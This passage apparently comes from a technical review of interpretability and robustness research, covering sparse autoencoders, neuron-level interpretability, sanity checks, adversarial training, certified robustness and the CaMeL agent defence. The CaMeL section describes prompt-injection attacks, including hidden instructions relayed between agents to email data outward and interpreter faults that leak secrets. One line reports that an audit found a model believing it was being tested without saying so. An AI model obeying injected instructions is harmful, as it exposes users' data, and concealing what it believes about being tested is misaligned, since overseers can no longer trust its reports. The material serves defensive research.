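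Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the concepts to suit the SAE, by finding the features and tags that matched best and steering with those. A developer usually starts with a particular concept, and the SAE may not have a feature for it. Their result supports the narrower claim that an SAE can steer well towards concepts for which labelled data reveal a good feature. To test the wider claim, researchers would fix a list of concepts in advance and give every method the same labelled examples.

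Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering controlled damage to the model. They think it is valuable for research, but do not recommend it for everyday products. If steering a model by turning up a feature makes it write about baseball, the feature's "baseball" label is unlikely to be an accident of the texts used to choose that label.

### Discovery and detection

Probing and steering tests start with a concept researchers already know. Some defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong use for them. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are still useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues broadly agree. They advise starting with an ordinary probe for a known target and trying direct steering before training an SAE. They consider an SAE more attractive when a large, reusable set of features will help answer many different questions.

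The argument has some force, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody can label a concept they have not thought of. The probing study contains two such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the best feature for telling human text from AI text responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature seemed to make mistakes on CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, but many of the sentences were mislabelled. The combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

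The researchers then showed that logistic regression could have revealed both problems. When they ran the human-or-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE, so this is weaker evidence for the baseline than if it had led them to the problems first. The SAE feature also kept an advantage on CoLA, where it matched the corrected labels of mislabelled sentences considerably more often than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

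SAEs have had other successes. In one that Kantamneni and colleagues mention, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. The researchers also point out that each favourable study they found examined a single example in detail.

Discovery has to be tested separately, with people or AI agents who do not know the answer in advance. One newer method has had roughly this kind of test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's activations in words, and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They then gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.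 Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Like SAEs, this method needs no labels, so it can be used for the same job. To show that SAEs are better for discovery, researchers would need to run an audit in which some agents have SAEs, others have language descriptions or ordinary probes, and all have the same amount of time.

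### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several groups challenged the reason for inventing SAEs, which was the theory of superposition: that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they have too few neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, argued that researchers had misread that evidence. The early image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to network design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a redesign at the same size should not have helped so much.

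Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3 32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

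The 90% figure contrasts sharply with the median rating of 0 in 2023, but the two come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A judge allowed to look for a connection between a neuron's jobs will often find one. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

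*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata (2026), provides more systematic evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that a neuron responds to from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

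*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the experiment on 23 open models with the same permitted rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation involving 286,000 of them is hard to follow. The 2.9% limit may also be less strict than it sounds, because a small rise in loss can undo a lot of training, as Bushnaq argued about SAEs.

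Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view of neurons by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

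This is a weaker property than having one meaning throughout. A neuron adds a·w to the model's running state, where a is its activation and w is a fixed list of numbers. When a is negative, the neuron adds a multiple of −w, which may represent a different concept. A neuron could therefore pass the test even if its meaning changes with the sign of a.

Direct comparisons of neurons and SAE features give mixed results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features can, which removes one supposed advantage of SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger had earlier found SAE features worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographical knowledge. However, Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Fereidouni and colleagues in which SAE features responded to single concepts more consistently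 than neurons did. That result supports the original claim on its original measure, but it is little evidence of whether the features are more useful.

Researchers have also begun to try neurons on the practical tests that SAEs struggled with. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Neurons come with the model, whereas an SAE has to be trained for each layer researchers want to study. An SAE that only matched neurons would therefore need extra training for the same result.

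## Can an interpretability method be told apart from a random one?

The comparisons so far have been between SAEs and other methods that work, such as linear probes and prompting. Researchers also use a much weaker baseline called a random control, which is the method being tested with its learned parts replaced by random ones. If the control scores as well as the real method, the score is not evidence that the method found anything the network had learned.

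How well a control does depends on what guessing would score. If s is the method's score, s₀ the control's and c the score from guessing, the control reproduces this share of the method's success:

(s₀ − c) / (s − c).

Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 0.50. A control that scores 0.52 reproduces 5% of the method's gain over guessing, and one that scores 0.86 reproduces 90%.

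### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which gives how much the class score S changes when each pixel of the image x changes slightly. Guided backpropagation alters this calculation by setting negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network. Its maps look more appealing, and researchers had often relied on appearance when developing such methods.

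Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

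Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, a coarser map based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier.

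Another method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Its result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the maps stayed similar after they randomised the weights, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

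### Objections to the saliency tests

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the study, had already explained the result for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly had helped develop the method, so they had a stake in the answer, but their explanation is easy to check. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel whose value is the same in the blank image. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, like the blank image, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. Without those pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what two random maps would show after being multiplied by the same image.

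The choice of images also affects the comparison. In standard test images, the object that determines the label is often the only one. Even a random network may respond to it, so a sound method can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore made images in which only one part determined the label. In one example, they placed a photograph of an espresso beside one of a baboon and trained the network to label the pair "espresso". Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both photographs for a random one.

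This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example maps and does not overturn the original finding for ordinary photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the tests measure similarity. A common measure, SSIM, depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so a map of pure noise gets a nearly perfect result on the tests. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass. They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers should leave a good map partly unchanged, because a pixel that the lower layers ignore cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do.

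They then blurred the regions each map ranked most important and measured the effect on the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test. Several of the researchers had developed a method that also does badly on the random-weights test and well on the blurring test, but the argument about noise holds regardless. Neither argument explains why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when all the layers were random.

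Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the similarity measure with

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after all weights are randomised, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, which is higher when the map is more disordered. The revised test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result. Rankings differed greatly between the old and new tests, and no method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. The maps from all ten methods changed at least a little, so all ten would pass a test that only checked whether the map depends on the weights.

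The tests are therefore better at detecting maps that ignore the network than at ranking maps that depend on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for such methods, similarly treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be of no practical use.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had another language model describe 100 features from each SAE and use each description to predict where the feature was active.

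The prediction scores for the largest trained model and its random copies overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores could be used to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random input each time a token occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore measure a consistent relationship between features and text, but that relationship can exist even if the language model has learned nothing.

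The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ is zero if the feature responds to a single token and rises as it responds to more. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. Features that respond to one token are easy to describe, which probably explains the random models' high scores.

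### Partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. But they began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They built lists of 100 activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They measured reconstruction by

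explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

In the more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common features. With the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none.

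These data may be harder than real ones because they have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B used one for every 14. But the data are easier in another respect, because the features occur independently of one another.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

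- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features add to the reconstruction stay random, but the SAE learns when to activate each feature.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate each feature stay random, but the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

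The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with 73,728 features. Probing here uses only the best feature. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
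| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, citing the controls' scores of 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. Each figure comes from the control that did best on that measure. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one, and neither control comes close to the trained SAE on both.

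The probing result is a serious problem for that measure, because the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, which scores 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The control isn't entirely random, though. Its encoder is trained, and its random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of the model's activations. When they were drawn evenly from all possible directions instead, the control scored 0.67.

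The editing result is weaker evidence, because the soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal. If r is a direction's random starting point, the direction can move as far as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v,

where v is any direction at right angles to r. If v is a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature to within 0.8, but a partial match may be enough for editing.

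Their own results support this explanation. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and keeping the directions entirely fixed lowered it to about 0.56. An edit that changes nothing would score roughly 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The frozen decoder therefore achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over that baseline.

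Across two models and two SAE designs, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

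### Do the same features recur?

Another way to check whether features reflect the model is to train an SAE twice with different random seeds and see whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design did.

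This is strong evidence against the idea that an SAE finds a single true list of a model's features. But it is also evidence that training finds something, because two independent sets of random directions in so many dimensions would have almost none in common. A frozen decoder would fail this test even if it did well on probing.

The amount of training data affects recurrence far more than reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched features from the 500-million-token run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the larger run's with 5 million tokens. Automated interpretability scores did not consistently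 improve with more data, and fell in some settings.

Features that fail to recur across runs may not be noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that such features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of dimensions that do recur. For example, two runs may find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of axes, so a researcher could trust the plane but not the label on either axis.

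A feature should also stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TopK SAEs on GPT-2. As the number of active features per token rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Many rare features barely made it into the active set, so a small change in wording could push them out. Some of these features may represent particular words, in which case they should disappear when those words change.

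Recurrence alone is not enough either. An edge detector gives the same map every time, and it still says nothing about the classifier.

### What a random control can overturn

When a random control scores well, the first thing to doubt is the measure. Heap and colleagues' results mean that a high interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found abstract concepts, even though the SAEs for trained models did find features that were less tied to specific words. Researchers who cited the score as evidence of such concepts would need other evidence, but their conclusion could still be right.

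Evidence against an interpretability method is stronger when its output stays the same after the learned parts are removed. Guided backpropagation's output barely changed on ordinary photographs, which undermines the claim that its clearer maps explain a classifier better than plain gradients do. Yona and Greenfeld's images narrow that criticism by showing that the method can respond to what a network has learned. The SAE controls are not comparable evidence against SAEs, because they keep some learned parts and still usually do worse than fully trained SAEs.

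Rankings of SAE designs are more vulnerable because the differences between designs are often small. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK scored 0.72 on probing at one layer of Gemma and JumpReLU scored 0.70, but JumpReLU was slightly ahead at a later layer. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. At the earlier layer, JumpReLU's control, a version with a frozen decoder, also scored 0.70, so probing could not distinguish the design from its control.

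Reconstruction varies much less between runs, so it can be used to rank designs consistently, but the ranking may not reflect how well the designs find features. On the artificial data with unequal frequencies, the four designs had almost the same explained variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, where its frozen controls also came close to the trained version.

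Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data and with the same settings as any new SAE design, then reporting the gap between the design and its controls on each measure over several runs. If researchers did the same for the older design, they could check whether the new one's higher score comes with a larger lead over its controls.

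## Which improvements have survived later tests?

Adversarial training is the oldest of the improvements that have held up, though it still leaves much unsolved.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues defined a robust classifier as one with low loss under the worst permitted change to each image, then trained networks to minimise that loss (a min-max objective). If the worst-case loss is low enough, no attack limited to permitted changes can make the network mislabel the image. But projected gradient descent (PGD), which they used to find these changes, only approximates the worst case, so the method depends on how close the approximation is.

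Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme values. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will also resist other attacks that rely on gradients. Training on weaker attacks did not give the same protection. With the perturbation limit ε set to 8, networks trained on a one-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

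"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectured that a network trained to resist one strong gradient attack, projected gradient descent, would also resist other gradient attacks. Later tests have largely supported this. Years of attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of the paper's CIFAR-10 network by only 3 points, to 44.04%, while an undefended network scores 0.0%. The paper's network for handwritten digits fell from 89.62% to 88.50% when Croce and Hein retested it. The most damaging attack on the digit network used no gradients and found adversarial examples that gradient attacks had missed, but on only about 2% of images. The improvement over ordinary training has therefore lasted, although the paper's hope that fully robust networks might be within reach has not come true.

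### More images and bigger networks

The largest lasting gains over plain adversarial training have come from training on more images. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra images has 65.87%.

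Generated images can replace the extra real ones. Later networks of that design reached 66.10% with 100 million generated images, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. Other training choices also differed between these papers, so the images may not account for the whole gain. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) systematically varied network size and the number and quality of generated images, and found that all three mattered.

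The network that held the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It was trained on 300 million generated images, using the TRADES version of the adversarial training objective. Better use of computing power also helped, since the same research showed that the previous record could be matched with 20% less training computation.

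Several methods that modify a trained network seemed to add a few more points. MeanSparse simplifies the network's internal features, and another method adds a neural ODE, a component based on differential equations. The table compares each modified network with the one it started from, using figures from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

| Addition | Images | Starting network (%) | Modified network, AutoAttack (%) | Modified network, lowest known (%) |
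|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All four additions looked like improvements under AutoAttack, but their leads disappeared under further attacks. The attack on MeanSparse computed gradients using a smooth substitute for the added step. For the neural ODE, attackers prepared images on the starting network and used them against the modified one. Two of the final gaps are under a point, so MeanSparse may do no harm in those cases, but it gives no advantage.

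The improvements that have lasted require much more computation than ordinary training. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The record network needed over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to classify pictures 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰, a billion times more. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% in their small study, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the training runs it is based on, so it is only a rough guide.

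Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended network. The record network is 5.8 points less accurate than the best undefended network.

Some evidence suggests that the gains on the leaderboard reflect a real change in how networks classify images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. They then estimated how many independent dimensions these images varied in. The estimate for an undefended CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real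 photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the estimate fell as robust accuracy rose. Even for the most robust networks, it was still far higher than for photographs, and these networks confidently classified many images that people would not recognise.

### Proofs of robustness

A proof can rule out every permitted change, including changes that no attack has found. Let C be the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the correct label. The true robust accuracy R then lies between C and the figure U measured by attacks:

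C ≤ R ≤ U.

If C_B > U_A, technique B is more robust than technique A on those images, and no later attack can reverse the order.

One improvement in classifying handwritten digits under attack has survived later tests. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) presented a network with a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack and a proven minimum of 93.32%. Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy to 93.96%, which is still above the proven minimum. Mądry and colleagues' network scores at most 88.50% with the same limit on changes to the images, so the newer network leads by at least 4.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the newer method could prove an accuracy of only 32.24%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 44.73%. Adversarial training without a proof does much better on CIFAR-10.

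Proofs of this kind usually require special training and work only for fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing avoids both restrictions, because it works with any classifier f. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ).

The noise η is normally distributed with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same label for every change smaller than

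R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In this formula, R is a distance called the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 to one value, or up to 16 to each of 100 values.

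The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from this move. Even for that classifier, the most common label keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, this falls to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64, at which point another label could take over. They also proved that the radius can't be larger unless we know more about f than these probabilities.

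In practice, researchers can't compute p_A exactly, so they estimate a lower bound from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a certified radius of 1.23, while 100,000 copies in agreement would give 1.90. A large certified radius therefore takes many runs of the classifier for each image.

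Smoothing was the first method to give such guarantees on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

A certificate covers only changes within its radius. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 produces a change of size 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example, so that certificate does not cover the strongest changes the CIFAR-10 leaderboard permits. It also does not cover most rotations or a sticker placed on an object. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other kinds of change, as well as negative results for smoothing.

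The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so researchers count it as a success only when the label is correct. The theorem applies only to programs that do what it assumes. If a developer adds noise with σ = 0.25 but enters 0.5 in the formula, every reported radius will be twice as large as it should be.

### Agents that limit what untrusted text can do

Prompt injection has no natural limit like ε, so a guarantee for a language-model agent has to be about its actions instead. The main example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection before CaMeL.

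Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the request but not the notes, and writes a short program to find the notes, get a summary and email it. An interpreter runs the program, using a quarantined model with no tools to read the notes and write the summary. Instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary but cannot add a second email to the program.

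In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its program allows, and the program depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

Untrusted data can also affect the contents of a permitted tool call, for example by supplying a false email address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Security policies check these labels before each tool call and allow or block it.

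These restrictions make the agent less useful. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built on similar principles. The results below are for the model MiMo-v2.5. Some of the attacked runs with CaMeL did not finish, so its totals are lower.

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
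|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no exceptions for untrusted data | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only about 1% of attacks. The 1% figure probably understates their value, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's program would never use, so the design defeated it without any policy. A test of the policies would need attacks that work through the tool calls a program already makes.

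In one of the successful attacks, the agent satisfied control-flow integrity but was still unsafe. The user had asked it to read a file and follow the instructions inside. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the text in the file decided which branch ran, so the attacker did not need to add anything to the program.

CaMeL's policies also have gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that CaMeL's use of Python made the flow of information hard to check. Garby and colleagues later found specific faults by studying the interpreter. For instance, CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving the variable unchanged. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks information, so repeated failures can leak a secret bit by bit. These faults weaken the protection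 of private data but do not allow an injection to rewrite the program.

Randori addresses such faults with a computer-checked proof that covers the interpreter. It also lets the agent make exceptions for particular untrusted data if it decides on them before reading the data. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had told the agent to follow when making a payment. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the user's request made the agent rely on the file.

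Randori completed more tasks than CaMeL did with its policies turned on, but this is only tentative evidence of an improvement. The comparison used just 16 different tasks, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its looser rules may explain part of its lead.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee fails when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, one agent read a database, a coordinating agent summarised the result, and a third was meant to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the third treated the coordinator's whole message as a trusted request and emailed the data to an outsider. The attack worked even though every agent followed its own program. This does not overturn the original claim, which concerned a single agent, but developers cannot assume that the guarantee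 extends to a group.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents, so 0.2% probably understates how vulnerable separate CaMeL agents are. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which also shows that the attacks were weak.

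Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL may therefore reduce usefulness less as models improve, but the loss is still substantial. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses related designs whose developers openly accept such a trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

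Systems that use only part of CaMeL may not provide the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a "CaMeL-style" control, which checked an agent's commands against a policy derived from the user's request, did not measurably reduce successful attacks. The control lacked CaMeL's separate program and quarantined model, and the paper limits its finding to this adaptation.

### What the lasting claims have in common

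In each case, the developers said precisely what they were protecting against. Their methods also went beyond testing against a list of known attacks. Adversarial training searches for new attacks on the current network at every step, while smoothing and CaMeL rely on arguments that cover every attack of a certain kind. Outsiders could examine the results because the developers released their networks or code. Garby and colleagues, for instance, found CaMeL's faults by reading and running its interpreter.

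These features do not guarantee that a claim will survive. Zhang and Xu also set a precise limit on changes, altered the images during training and released their network, but their claim was still overturned. Mądry and colleagues' method may have held up partly because its training matches the goal more closely. It searches directly for the changes that most increase the network's error, which are also the changes a good attack looks for. This explanation rests on only a few cases. Researchers have also had far less time to break CaMeL than adversarial training, and Nasr and colleagues left designs of its kind out of their October 2025 retest.

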